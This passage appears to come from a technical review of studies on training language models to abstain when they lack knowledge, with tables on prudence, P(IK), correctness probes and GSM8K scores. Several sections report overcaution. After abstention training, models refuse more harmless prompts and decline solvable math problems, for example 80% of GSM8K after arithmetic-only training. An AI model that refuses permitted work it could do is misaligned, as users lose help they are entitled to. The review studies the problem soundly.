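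*Alignment for Honesty* has the best design of these studies for distinguishing wanted transfer from over-refusal. Its researchers trained the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2-chat on 8,000 TriviaQA questions and tested it on three other datasets. Non-AmbigQA is a subset of Natural Questions with clear questions and unambiguous answers. PUQA has 1,000 questions about scientific literature published in 2023, which the model cannot have seen. PKQA has 1,000 questions that the model generated and answered correctly before training. A model that has merely become reluctant to answer will do well on PUQA and badly on PKQA.

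They compared prompting with training on several kinds of data. The simplest kind counts a question as known if at least one of ten sampled replies is right. It pairs known questions with a correct answer and the rest with a refusal. Another kind does the same but adds a phrase to each correct answer that expresses confidence, based on how many of the ten replies were right. A third kind includes all ten replies to each question but replaces the wrong ones with refusals, so a question with seven right replies appears seven times with an answer and three times with a refusal. The table gives the prudence scores (higher is better) and over-conservativeness scores (lower is better) introduced earlier.

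| Method | Prudence: TriviaQA | Prudence: Non-AmbigQA | Prudence: PUQA | Over-conservativeness: TriviaQA | Over-conservativeness: Non-AmbigQA | Over-conservativeness: PKQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 34% | 20% | 29% | 13% | 5% | 2% |
| Answer or refusal | 48% | 31% | 34% | 10% | 10% | 8% |
| Confidence in words | 59% | 51% | 80% | 11% | 14% | 4% |
| All ten replies | 68% | 65% | 86% | 16% | 24% | 9% |

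The model trained on all ten replies declined 86% of the questions whose answers it could not know and 9% of those whose answers it certainly knew. This result rules out indiscriminate refusal, which the results on FalseQA, NEC and ALCUNA do not. The test is easy, though, because the two collections lie at opposite extremes. Every question in PUQA also concerns recent scientific literature, so the model could have learned to decline based on the type of question, regardless of whether it knew the answer.

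Non-AmbigQA is harder because its known and unknown questions look alike. The same model's prudence was nearly as high there as on TriviaQA, but its over-conservativeness rose from 16% to 24%. The tendency to decline carried over almost fully, but more of the refusals were on questions the model could have answered. The new ParaRel subjects showed the same pattern, with an older model and a different change of dataset.

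The training sets in the two middle rows of the table use the same rule for sorting questions but word the answers to the known ones differently. Adding a phrase of confidence to those answers raised refusals on PUQA from 34% to 80%, while refusals on PKQA fell from 8% to 4%. A lower or higher threshold would have moved both figures in the same direction, so the model must have become better at telling the two collections apart. On Non-AmbigQA, prudence rose by 20 points, but over-conservativeness also rose by 4. Even so, a developer who wants refusals to transfer may gain more from including degrees of confidence in the training answers to known questions than from adding more refusals.

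## What carries over inside the model

In the tests on new factual questions, models still declined to answer some questions, but more of their refusals were on questions they could have answered. Two changes inside the model could explain this. The training may have taught the model to act on an internal estimate of whether it knows the answer, and that estimate may be less accurate on new questions. Or the training may have made the model more likely to decline in general.

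If an estimate carries over to a new task, the model should mostly refuse questions it would get wrong, and it should refuse few questions on tasks it does well. If a general tendency to refuse carries over instead, refusals should rise by a similar amount on every task, and the refused questions should be about as easy as the answered ones.

In practice the predictions can be hard to tell apart. Suppose a model's doubt about a question ranges from 0 to 1, and the model declines when its doubt exceeds 0.7. A stronger general tendency to decline would lower that cut-off, say to 0.4. On trivia, where doubt roughly tracks the error rate, the additional questions the model declines are still ones it is more likely to get wrong than those it answers. But on a task where its doubt is 0.5 for every question, whether or not it would succeed, its refusal rate jumps from zero to 100%. The harm from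 a general tendency to decline therefore depends on how well the model's doubt predicts its errors on the new task.

### A trained estimate of "I know"

Researchers can study the estimate separately from any habit of declining. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters to predict P(IK), the probability that they would answer a given question correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question. If 20 were right, the training data contained the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". An extra output on the model gave the estimate as a single number after the question and before any answer. This training never rewarded the model for declining.

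The researchers then tested the estimate on four other tasks: supplying the last word of a passage (LAMBADA), arithmetic, writing short Python functions, and solving school mathematics problems that take several steps (GSM8K).

They measured the ranking with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen question the model knows gets a higher P(IK) than one it doesn't know. A question counts as known if more than half of the sampled answers are right. Random ranking would score 0.5. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, so it also depends on calibration. Lower is better, and a model that always gave 50% would score 0.25. The table shows both measures for the largest model, after training on TriviaQA alone and after training on every task except GSM8K.

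| Task | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier score, trivia only | Brier score, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The trivia-trained estimate ranked sums even better than trivia questions, perhaps because longer numbers make a hard sum easy to spot. But it was poorly calibrated on arithmetic, with a Brier score more than four times the score after training that included arithmetic. On new tasks the estimates were mostly too low, so a model that declined to answer whenever P(IK) fell below a fixed threshold would tend to decline sums it could do. Because the ranking is good, a lower threshold would fix most of this.

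On LAMBADA, a different threshold would help much less, because the trivia-trained model's estimates of whether it knew the answer, P(IK), separated the passages it could answer from those it couldn't only slightly better than chance. The estimates were also uniformly low and scored worse than a constant 50% would have. If the model had declined whenever P(IK) fell below 50%, it would have declined nearly every passage, even though it was never trained to decline. A refusal rate that rises across a whole task is therefore weak evidence of a general tendency to decline, since badly calibrated estimates can have the same effect.

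The ranking on GSM8K was also weak after trivia training, with an AUROC of 0.624. The Brier score means little here because the model failed most of the problems. Adding the other three tasks raised the AUROC to 0.752 without any GSM8K training, so more varied training data made the estimate transfer better. But the model went from mostly underconfident to overconfident on these problems, and a threshold chosen on the training tasks would still have been wrong.

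The estimate also responded to information in the prompt. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the largest model had a P(IK) of 18%. This rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question. Average P(IK) on TriviaQA also rose when Kadavath and colleagues supplied the relevant article, especially if the article was short. Abstention must respond to supplied text in this way to transfer well to questions with documents, and a model that had only learned to avoid obscure subjects would not do so. On GSM8K, P(IK) generally rose as the researchers revealed more of the solution. For the model trained on four tasks, it fell when the hint came from a different problem, but hints that led to a wrong answer partly misled the model.

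P(IK) could still mainly estimate how hard a question is for language models in general, and depend little on what the particular model remembers. To check this, the researchers trained two 12-billion-parameter models that had learned from different collections of text. On the 650 test questions that only model A answered correctly, A's average P(IK) was 46% and B's was 41%. On the 826 that only B answered correctly, B's was 48% and A's was 41%. So each model had some information about itself, which raised its average P(IK) on these questions five to seven percentage points above the other model's. The comparison may understate how much information each had, because many of these questions were probably near the limit of what both models knew.

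The researchers also trained each model to predict the other's success. Model A predicted B's success with an AUROC of 0.846, compared with 0.872 for B itself, and B predicted A's success as well as A did. Evidently, much of the information used in these predictions is common to both models. If that information consists of signs that a trivia question is hard, such as an obscure name, it will be of little use on tasks that are hard for other reasons.

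### Correctness probes and mathematics

Kadavath and colleagues changed the whole model to obtain P(IK). Researchers can also leave the model unchanged and train a probe, a small classifier that makes predictions from the model's activations (the numbers its layers compute as it processes a text). If a probe can predict whether the model's coming answer will be right, the activations contained that information without any abstention training.

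Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, did this for six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded the activations at the last token of each TriviaQA question, before the model produced any of its answer. They averaged the activations for questions the model then answered correctly and, separately, for those it answered wrongly. The difference between the two averages is a direction w. A new question with activations h gets the score

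(h − μ) · w / ‖w‖,

where μ is the midpoint between the averages. The score is simply how far the question lies towards the "correct" side. The researchers then applied the trivia direction to other collections of questions.

| Test questions | AUROC, range over six models |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 |
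| Which country won an Olympic event | 0.59–0.77 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 |
| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 |

The direction works about as well on simple arithmetic, such as 5 plus 2, as it does on trivia, but it hardly works on the word problems in GSM8K. A lack of training data doesn't explain this failure, because about 160 trivia questions were enough for a usable direction, and adding more left the GSM8K result near chance.

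They also trained a classifier on only the question's text, using embeddings from a separate OpenAI model. It beat the probe on TriviaQA for five of the six models, but on arithmetic its AUROC fell to between 0.34 and 0.53. So the probe was using information about the model's own state that the question's wording does not supply. But for Llama 3.3 70B, the largest of the six, asking the model for its confidence ranked its arithmetic answers better than the probe did (0.91 against 0.84).

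Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that models represent factual and arithmetic correctness separately, but their arithmetic result fits this poorly. A more plausible dividing line runs between answers a model can produce at once, such as capitals or small sums, and answers that take several steps. Probes trained on GSM8K did reasonably well on it, so the activations contain some advance information about whether the model will solve a word problem, but along a different direction from the one for trivia.

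None of the six models in the probe study solved more than 44.3% of the GSM8K problems, but one of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, solved 63% in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The probe study's prompt may have left the models little room to work through the problems, in which case the probe was predicting a different kind of success from the one a user would see. But Kadavath and colleagues included worked reasoning in their GSM8K answers, and P(IK) trained on trivia still reached only 0.62 there. The prompt alone therefore probably doesn't explain the weak transfer to word problems.

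Some of the models in the probe study replied "I don't know" without being told to. The questions that drew this reply scored lower than the ones the models answered wrongly, which suggests that abstention in ordinary chat models already follows an internal estimate of correctness. But the researchers counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer when they computed the direction, which may explain part of the difference in scores. The probe therefore can't fully separate an estimate of correctness from a tendency to decline questions.

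### Familiar names and the default refusal

For factual questions, researchers have found a likely source for part of the estimate. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for it in Gemma 2, a family of small Google models. A sparse autoencoder describes a model's activations as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature has its own direction, and researchers work out what it represents from the texts that activate it.

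They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. For each feature, they calculated the difference between how often it was active on known entities and on unknown ones, then selected the features that best separated the two groups across all four types. One feature is active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the non-existent "20 Angry Men".

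These features affect whether the model declines. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the 2-billion-parameter chat model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, where it had previously declined only some. The same change made it decline a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-entity feature had a smaller effect in the other direction, and in one example the model then invented details about a player who does not exist. Changing a feature and observing the result gives stronger evidence than a probe can. But the change was about twice the size of the activations already present, which is far from normal operation, and the effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter version and in Llama 3.1 8B.

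Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model, before any chat training, and the same features control refusals in the chat model. They conclude that fine-tuning attached refusals to an existing mechanism. This would explain why abstention training on a few subjects spreads to others. If the base model already separates familiar films, songs and cities from unfamiliar ones, the training only has to connect "unfamiliar" with "decline". But a mechanism that recognises entities is useful mainly for tasks that depend on recalling facts about them. The researchers caution that this kind of self-knowledge may be specific to factual recall.

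When the unknown-entity feature is strong, it not only prompts a refusal but also makes later parts of the model attend less to the name, which they need to do to retrieve the stored facts. A model pushed into declining a question about a famous player may therefore have partly lost access to the answer. The same researchers also found a feature in an earlier Gemma chat model that seems to represent uncertainty more broadly and is active on phrases such as "remains under investigation". Measured before the model answers, this feature separates right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. It could help abstention spread more widely than name recognition does, but the test used the same kinds of factual questions.

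In 2025, Anthropic researchers proposed a related account of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small chat model, in which the model declines by default. Features connected with the assistant's role in a conversation activate "can't answer" features regardless of the question. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, other features inhibit this default when the model recognises a familiar subject, and the model answers. The mechanism fails when the model recognises a name but lacks the particular fact. In one of the researchers' examples, the model was asked for a paper by an author whose name it recognised, and it gave a wrong title instead of declining.

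Abstention training could make the inhibiting features in such a circuit more accurate, so that they no longer respond to a familiar name when the model doesn't know the fact. It could also strengthen the default refusal. The model would then still answer a question about a celebrity, but it might refuse a request that contains nothing familiar, and refusals would rise on tasks far from the training data. The Anthropic account describes a finished model, so it can't show which of these changes abstention training makes.

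Even for facts, familiarity is an imperfect guide to whether a model's answer is right. *No Answer Needed* lists the wrong answers that had the highest correctness scores in Mistral 7B Instruct, and one of them gives the birth year of A. A. Milne, the author of *Winnie-the-Pooh*, as 1892 instead of 1882. A right answer to a question about the actor Jim Carter had one of the lowest scores among the right answers. A forum post, *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, describes a case in which Gemma, prompted in Arabic, placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. Changing the entity features still affected Gemma's answers in that case, although the stored fact was wrong.

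Familiarity with a name hardly matters for a calculation. One GSM8K problem asks how many clips Natalia sold in total if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May. The model has no stored facts about this Natalia and needs none, because the answer is 48 + 24 = 72. It has to choose the right operations and carry them out correctly. If each step independently succeeds 98% of the time, the model will get a three-step problem right 94% of the time and a twenty-step problem right 67% of the time. A model may also have a good deal stored about a famous theorem and still fail to apply it correctly.

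After training on factual questions, a model may therefore decide whether to attempt a math problem by how familiar its content is. It could then refuse unfamiliar problems it would solve and attempt familiar ones it would get wrong.

### Overlap with safety refusals

If abstention training strengthens a general tendency to decline, refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety should have something in common inside the model. Son and colleagues looked for this with 213 matched sets of four prompts. In one set, the user asks for the phone number of a character in a novel, which the model should decline to give because no such number exists. In the matching safety prompt, the user asks for the number of a private person who lives in the user's building. Each prompt has a control that the model should answer. The control for the first is a request for the number of the Library of Congress,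 and the control for the second is a request for the number of the building's management office.

The knowledge prompts are unanswerable questions about invented or unverifiable things, not the unknown questions that refusal-aware tuning uses. Most of the 20 topics are also sensitive, including personal data, forged documents and cybersecurity, because the safety prompts had to match. The researchers kept only the sets on which all six models refused and answered as intended. The models were three ordinary chat models (Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it) and versions of them that the researchers had fine-tuned for abstention and then for safety.

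For each layer, they subtracted the activations for each control from those for its refusal prompt and averaged the differences over the 213 sets. This gives one direction for knowledge refusal and one for safety refusal. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. In the six models, the two directions were most alike at a layer between a quarter and halfway through the network, where their similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79, an angle of roughly 37 to 46 degrees. Two newer models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, had similarities of 0.78 and 0.72.

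Son and colleagues also split each direction into a common part and a part specific to its type, and report that the common part has a length of 0.92 to 0.95. This length adds no evidence beyond the cosine, because it follows from the cosine. They define the common direction as the one halfway between the two, so for a cosine of c the common part has length √((1 + c)/2). That is 0.92 when c is 0.70 and 0.95 when c is 0.79. Even two perpendicular directions, which have a cosine of 0, would have common parts of length 0.71.

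The overlap might also come from how the researchers built the prompts. They ruled out shared wording as the explanation by showing that the activations for the two refusal prompts are less alike than those for the two controls. But their instructions for writing both types of control favoured public institutions and official processes. In the phone-number example, both refusal prompts concern an individual and both controls concern an organisation. Part of the common direction could represent that difference rather than refusal. A separate collection of 125 matched sets, based on an existing safety test, gave a similar cosine of 0.76 in Qwen3.5-9B, so the result does not depend on the original 213 sets.

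The researchers then trained probes to separate refusal prompts from their controls, and tested each probe on both types. The table shows the accuracy at the layer with the highest cosine similarity. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | Accuracy, range over six models |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge refusal | Knowledge refusal | 0.95–0.96 |
| Safety refusal | Safety refusal | 0.82–0.86 |
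| Safety refusal | Knowledge refusal | 0.80–0.86 |
| Knowledge refusal | Safety refusal | 0.58–0.63 |

A probe trained on safety refusals detects knowledge refusals about as well as safety refusals, while one trained on knowledge refusals does little better than chance on safety refusals. Son and colleagues propose that a model first settles on refusing, through a mechanism shared by both types, and then specifies the reason in its last layers. In their account, safety refusals depend more on the shared mechanism, and knowledge refusals depend more on a later assessment of whether the question is answerable.

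The asymmetry may have a simpler cause. Invented names make the knowledge prompts easy to recognise, so a probe trained on them could reach 95% accuracy by detecting unfamiliar entities, as the features in Gemma 2 do. That would not help with safety prompts about real people. Accuracy also depends on the probe's cut-off. If the safety prompts and their controls all fell on the same side of a cut-off fitted to knowledge prompts, accuracy would be 50% even if the probe ranked the two groups perfectly. An AUROC would show whether the direction failed to transfer or only the cut-off did.

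Cosine similarities and probes provide correlational evidence, so they don't establish whether the model uses what they detect. The researchers took the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model begins its reply. Both kinds of refusal often begin with an apology, so the activations would be somewhat similar even if unrelated processes produced the two refusals. The similarity peaks well before the final layers, which is some evidence against the shared opening as the explanation but does not rule it out.

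Adding either direction to the activations for harmless control prompts made the models refuse more often. The effect was large in the fine-tuned Llama, moderate in Qwen and small in Gemma. This shows that the directions can cause refusals, but not that refusals normally depend on them or that abstention training works by strengthening the part they share. The cosine between the two directions was slightly lower in the fine-tuned models than in the originals (0.75 against 0.79 for Llama), but those models had received both kinds of training, so the change can't be attributed to either one.

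A more direct test is to train a model only to abstain and see whether it refuses more harmless requests. When Son and colleagues did this, refusals of harmless prompts that sound dangerous rose from 26% to 60% in Llama and from 35% to 55% in Qwen, but fell from 83% to 69% in Gemma. A general tendency to decline would produce the rises in Llama and Qwen, which occurred even though the training method, CRaFT, is meant to limit over-refusal. Gemma's high starting rate left little room for an increase but does not explain the fall.

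## Mathematics and reasoning after training on factual questions

The abstention training that made Llama and Qwen refuse more harmless requests also lowered their scores in mathematics. Son and colleagues report that Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on the word problems in GSM8K fell from 65.5% to 42.3%, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's fell from 62.6% to 37.5%. The models may have begun to say "I don't know" to problems they could solve, but the experiment recorded only the share of right answers, so it did not separate refusals from wrong answers. In an older experiment that counted refusals separately, a model trained to abstain on sums declined most word problems.

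### Deciding before the working

Refusal-aware tuning trains a model to refuse unknown questions from the first word of its reply, so the model learns to decide whether to answer before it has written anything. This matters little for short factual questions, but the working on a math word problem shows how likely the answer is to be right. The model may find an easy method partway through, or it may reach an impossible result, such as a negative number of apples.

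Suppose a model would solve 95% of 600 problems and 30% of another 400, but can't tell the two groups apart until it has worked through them. On first reading, every problem has a 69% chance of success. If a correct answer earns one point and a mistake loses one, the abstention threshold is 50%. A model that decides immediately attempts everything and scores 690 − 310 = 380 points. A model that works through each problem before deciding declines the 400 harder ones and scores 570 − 30 = 540. If a mistake loses three points, the threshold is 75%. The model that decides immediately declines everything and scores 0, while the one that waits scores 570 − 90 = 480. The early estimate of 69% is perfectly calibrated, but relying on it leads the model to attempt too many problems when the penalty is one point and decline too many when it is three.

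Working through a problem before answering does not guarantee a good decision about whether to abstain, though. In *When Not to Answer*, Saadat, Sogir and colleagues (2024) gave four OpenAI models 2,000 multiple-choice word problems, half of which had been made unanswerable. The last option was "I don't know" or none of the above. The basic prompt forbade explanation. When asked for step-by-step working instead, GPT-4 chose the last option more often on the unanswerable problems, as it should, but also on the answerable ones. Their measure of mistaken abstention, which weights each case by the model's stated confidence from 1 to 5, rose from 0.011 to 0.145 for GPT-4 and from 0.01 to 0.23 for GPT-4o. Because of the weighting, 0.23 could mean that GPT-4o abstained on as few as 5% of the answerable problems. Some of these cases may also be calculation errors, since a model whose result matches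 none of the listed numbers would choose "none of the above" even if it were confident in that result.

### Scores before and after abstention training

Son and colleagues used CRaFT to train the models to abstain. The table shows the models' scores before and after this training, in per cent. The last two columns show the share of harmless prompts the models refused in XSTest, a test made up of requests that sound dangerous.

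| Model | GSM8K before | GSM8K after | MMLU before | MMLU after | Harmless prompts refused before | Harmless prompts refused after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 65.50 | 42.30 | 62.90 | 65.51 | 26.40 | 59.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.62 | 37.45 | 69.00 | 70.77 | 35.25 | 54.80 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47.58 | 45.24 | 71.18 | 65.24 | 82.80 | 68.60 |

Llama lost 35% of its right answers on GSM8K and Qwen lost 40%. Gemma lost only 2.3 percentage points, which could be due to chance on a test of about 1,300 problems. Gemma's refusals on TriviaQA still rose from 12% to 37%, so a model can evidently learn to abstain on factual questions without much harm to its mathematics.

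The rise in MMLU scores for Llama and Qwen is weak evidence that the training did no general damage. MMLU requires only a letter as an answer, so it would not reveal a loss of ability to write out working. The scores may also be contaminated, because the multiple-choice version of CRaFT in Zhu and colleagues takes its training questions from MMLU's test set. If Son and colleagues reused that data and tested on the same questions, scores would probably rise somewhat whatever happened to the models' other abilities.

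### Baselines below the published scores

All three models did much worse on GSM8K before the training than their published scores would predict. Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3 8B* page lists 79.6% for the chat version of Llama, 14 points higher than in Son and colleagues. The *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) lists 91.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 76.7% for Gemma-2-9B, each 29 points higher. (The Gemma figure is a measurement by Qwen's developers, not Google's own.)

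Part of the gap probably comes from how much working the models could show. The published Llama score comes from a prompt with eight worked examples, which encourage the model to reason in steps. Son and colleagues limited all generated text to 256 tokens, a little under 200 English words. If that limit applied to GSM8K, a model that wrote out long working would have been cut off before reaching the answer.

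The prompt may also have encouraged refusals. The untrained Llama declined 31% of Natural Questions in this experiment. Zhu and colleagues found that the same model declined none of them with a plain prompt and 30% when told to say "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. So Son and colleagues probably gave a similar instruction, at least for factual questions. If they gave it for GSM8K too, the baseline lost some of its points to refusals.

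The XSTest baselines in Son and colleagues are also unusual. Gemma refused 83% of the prompts before any further training. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which presents a collection of harmless requests that sound dangerous, reports that a set of models rejected 12% of XSTest prompts on average. The two papers used different models and judges, but those differences are unlikely to explain all of a gap this large.

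The comparison before and after training is still fair if the prompt and the limit on answer length stayed the same. But the models were already not using much of their ability under these conditions, and a modest change in answer length or readiness to answer could change the score substantially. The fall might be much smaller with worked examples in the prompt and a higher length limit.

### Refusals, shorter working or forgetting

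Refusals alone could account for the whole fall in GSM8K accuracy. If the trained models declined problems at random and solved the others as often as before, Llama would have to decline 35% of GSM8K and Qwen 40%. These rates are plausible, since after the training Llama declined 40% of TriviaQA and 63% of Natural Questions, and Qwen declined 45% and 54%.

Writing out fewer steps could also account for a fall of this size. The target replies in CRaFT are single letters, brief facts or "I don't know", so every example teaches the model to reply briefly. Experiments by Zhang, Xu and colleagues suggest how much the style of the training data can matter. The base version of Llama-3-8B solved 51% of GSM8K after they fine-tuned it on a general collection of instructions, and 81% when they used long reasoning traces instead. For Qwen2.5-7B the figures were 69% and 92%. Neither collection was meant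 to teach abstention, and the differences are as large as the falls in Son and colleagues. The traces probably taught some mathematics as well, so the whole difference can't be due to length.

Fine-tuning can also damage what a model knows, even when the training data contain no refusals. As a control, Zhu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ordinary TriviaQA questions and answers. The model's accuracy on new TriviaQA questions fell from 66.8% to 55.0%, and its wrong answers rose from 33.2% to 38.1%, so refusals can't explain all of the loss. Son and colleagues did not train a control of this kind.

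Son and colleagues trained some versions that are relevant to forgetting. After abstention training, they trained the models further on FalseReject, whose long target replies separate the safe reading of a request from the unsafe one and answer the safe one in detail. They also tried the two kinds of training in the opposite order and mixed together. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems solved.

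| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.50 | 62.62 | 47.58 |
| Abstention only | 42.30 | 37.45 | 45.24 |
| Safety only | 50.34 | 71.11 | 50.87 |
| Abstention, then safety | 66.57 | 70.05 | 51.75 |
| Safety, then abstention | 35.31 | 60.24 | 45.31 |
| Both, mixed together | 52.28 | 61.57 | 46.28 |

Safety training after abstention training raised the GSM8K score by 24 points for Llama and 33 for Qwen, leaving one model slightly above its starting score and the other well above. Son and colleagues chose this order for their main experiments partly because of its GSM8K scores, but the gains are too large to come from chance differences among the few versions they compared. The models are unlikely to have relearned the mathematics from FalseReject. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues added that data to a general training set, GSM8K rose by 0.2 points for Llama-3-8B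 and 4 points for Qwen2.5-7B, and it fell slightly for three smaller models. The recipe from Zhang, Xu and colleagues includes about nine general examples for every one from FalseReject, so if Son and colleagues followed it, their models may have seen some worked mathematics. Even so, abstention training most likely suppressed the models' mathematical ability without removing it.

The recovery does not show what had lowered the mathematics scores. FalseReject trains a model to answer where it might have declined and to write at length, so it would reverse both unnecessary refusals and overly short working. The opposite order, with safety training before abstention training, is more informative. Qwen trained this way refused 66% of the harmless XSTest prompts and 44% of TriviaQA questions, compared with 55% and 45% after abstention training alone. If a general tendency to decline had caused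 the fall in mathematics, the two versions should have had similar GSM8K scores, but Qwen solved 60% with both kinds of training and 37% with abstention training alone. Perhaps the safety training had strengthened a habit of writing things out, which the later abstention training only partly undid. Llama does not fit this explanation, because its GSM8K score was lowest, at 35%, when abstention training came second.

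Training a model to refuse doesn't necessarily affect its mathematics. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) varied the components of the refusals used in safety training and found negligible differences in scores on GSM8K and several other general tests. Dangerous requests look very different from math problems, so a model can easily learn to keep safety refusals out of mathematics. The boundary is less clear when a model is trained to refuse trivia questions it can't answer. The study's GSM8K prompts also included solved examples, which would discourage both refusals and short working.

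To separate the causes, a researcher would need to count refusals on GSM8K and then make the model attempt the problems it declined. Pan and colleagues use a second pass of this kind for factual questions. Let a be the original model's accuracy, r the share of problems that the trained model declines, s its accuracy on the problems it attempts, and f its accuracy on the declined problems when it has to answer them. The fall in accuracy is then

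a − (1 − r)s = rf + [a − (1 − r)s − rf].

The first term on the right, rf, is the loss due to refusals, and the bracket is the loss that remains when the model attempts every problem. Llama's score fell by 23.2 points in total. If it had declined 30% of the problems and could solve half of those, refusals would account for 15 points and other causes for 8.2. Repeating the second pass with a request for full working and no tight length limit would divide the remainder. Any points recovered would have been lost to shortened or truncated working, and the rest to forgetting or some other lasting damage. The examples in the prompt would have to show worked solutions, because short trivia-style answers could make the model skip its working and so cause the loss that the test is meant to detect.

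### Abstention trained on arithmetic

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rejection Improves Reliability*, trained Llama-2-7b-chat to abstain on mathematics directly, and they counted refusals. They sampled several answers to each of 10,000 arithmetic problems and used the results to build preference pairs. They ranked a right answer above a refusal when every sampled answer was right, a refusal above a wrong answer when none was, and a right answer above a wrong one when only some were. They trained a reward model on these pairs to score replies, then used its scores to train the chat model by reinforcement learning. They call the method reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback (RLKF).

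With its standard cautious prompt, the original model declined 45% of 1,000 arithmetic test problems, answered 24% correctly and got 31% wrong. After RLKF, it declined 56%, answered 32% correctly and got 12% wrong. Xu and colleagues report that the original model declined all types of problem at similar rates, whereas the trained model's rates clearly differed by type.

| Type of sum | Right after RLKF | Wrong after RLKF | Declined after RLKF |
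|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 72.8% | 22.8% | 4.4% |
| Subtraction | 28.3% | 14.3% | 57.4% |
| Multiplication | 8.4% | 1.7% | 89.9% |
| Division | 18.6% | 8.7% | 72.7% |
| One or two digits | 41.2% | 10.5% | 48.3% |
| Three to five digits | 25.7% | 12.8% | 61.5% |

Xu and colleagues say that refusals became less common for addition, subtraction and small numbers, and more common for multiplication and division. They show the earlier rates only in a chart. If those rates were all close to the overall 45%, refusals clearly fell for addition, but they must have risen for subtraction and can hardly have fallen for small numbers.

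This is mostly the desired behaviour, but the model could have achieved much of it by looking only at the operation. It declined nine in ten multiplications and hardly any additions, although it got nearly a quarter of the additions wrong. A model that assessed each problem individually would presumably have declined more of the additions. Arithmetic makes it unusually easy to learn when to decline, because the operation and the number of digits are visible before any working. The difficulty of most word problems is less visible.

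The refusals were much less well targeted on GSM8K than on sums. Without a system prompt, the original model attempted nearly every GSM8K problem and solved 24.6%, close to the 25.7% that Microsoft lists for Llama 2 7B, so this baseline looks sound. After RLKF, the model declined 43% of the problems and solved 17.0%. Its accuracy on the problems it attempted rose only from 25% to 30%, compared with a rise from 38% to 73% on sums. On sums, the trained model scores better than both the unprompted original and a model that never answers if the penalty for a wrong answer is between 0.09 and 2.7 times the reward for a right one. On GSM8K, that range is only 0.23 to 0.42.

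Xu and colleagues used 2,000 GSM8K problems to train the reward model and another 1,000 in the reinforcement learning, although they call GSM8K out-of-domain. They left out the reference answers and preferred a refusal when no single answer made up more than half of the samples. The experiment is therefore more a test of learning from unlabeled problems than of transfer.

A second version is a better test of transfer to a new type of task, because Xu and colleagues trained it only on the arithmetic data, using ordinary fine-tuning. It declined 10% of the arithmetic problems, down from 45% for the original model with the cautious prompt, but it declined 80% of GSM8K problems, up from 54%. It solved 4.7% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 10.4% for the original with the cautious prompt and 24.6% without it. It was right on 23% of the problems it attempted, the same as the original with the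 cautious prompt, so the extra refusals were not concentrated on problems it would have got wrong. This is collateral over-refusal, and a general tendency to decline can't be the whole cause, because the model declined fewer arithmetic problems than before. It may have learned to decline any problem that didn't look like plain arithmetic.

On word problems, the reward model tended to favour answering, whereas the chat model fine-tuned on the same sums tended to refuse. Xu and colleagues tested how often the reward model scored the better of two replies higher, which would happen half the time by chance. After training on general preferences and sums, it scored a refusal above a wrong answer in 83% of cases for sums that the chat model always got wrong, but in only 42% of cases for such problems in GSM8K. For GSM8K problems that the chat model always got right, it favoured the right answer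 92% of the time. The general preferences had already taught the reward model to favour answers, and the chat model was already declining more than half of GSM8K under its cautious prompt. Adding the unmarked GSM8K problems to the reward model's training raised the rate at which it correctly favoured refusals from 42% to 65%, but lowered the rate at which it favoured right answers from 92% to 71%.

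A fixed confidence threshold did not transfer between sums and GSM8K either. Xu and colleagues had the original model answer every question, and withheld an answer if the model gave it a probability below the threshold. With a threshold chosen on sums, they withheld 18% of the answers to sums but 1% of the answers to GSM8K. With a threshold chosen on GSM8K, they withheld 58% of the answers to GSM8K and 65% of the answers to sums.

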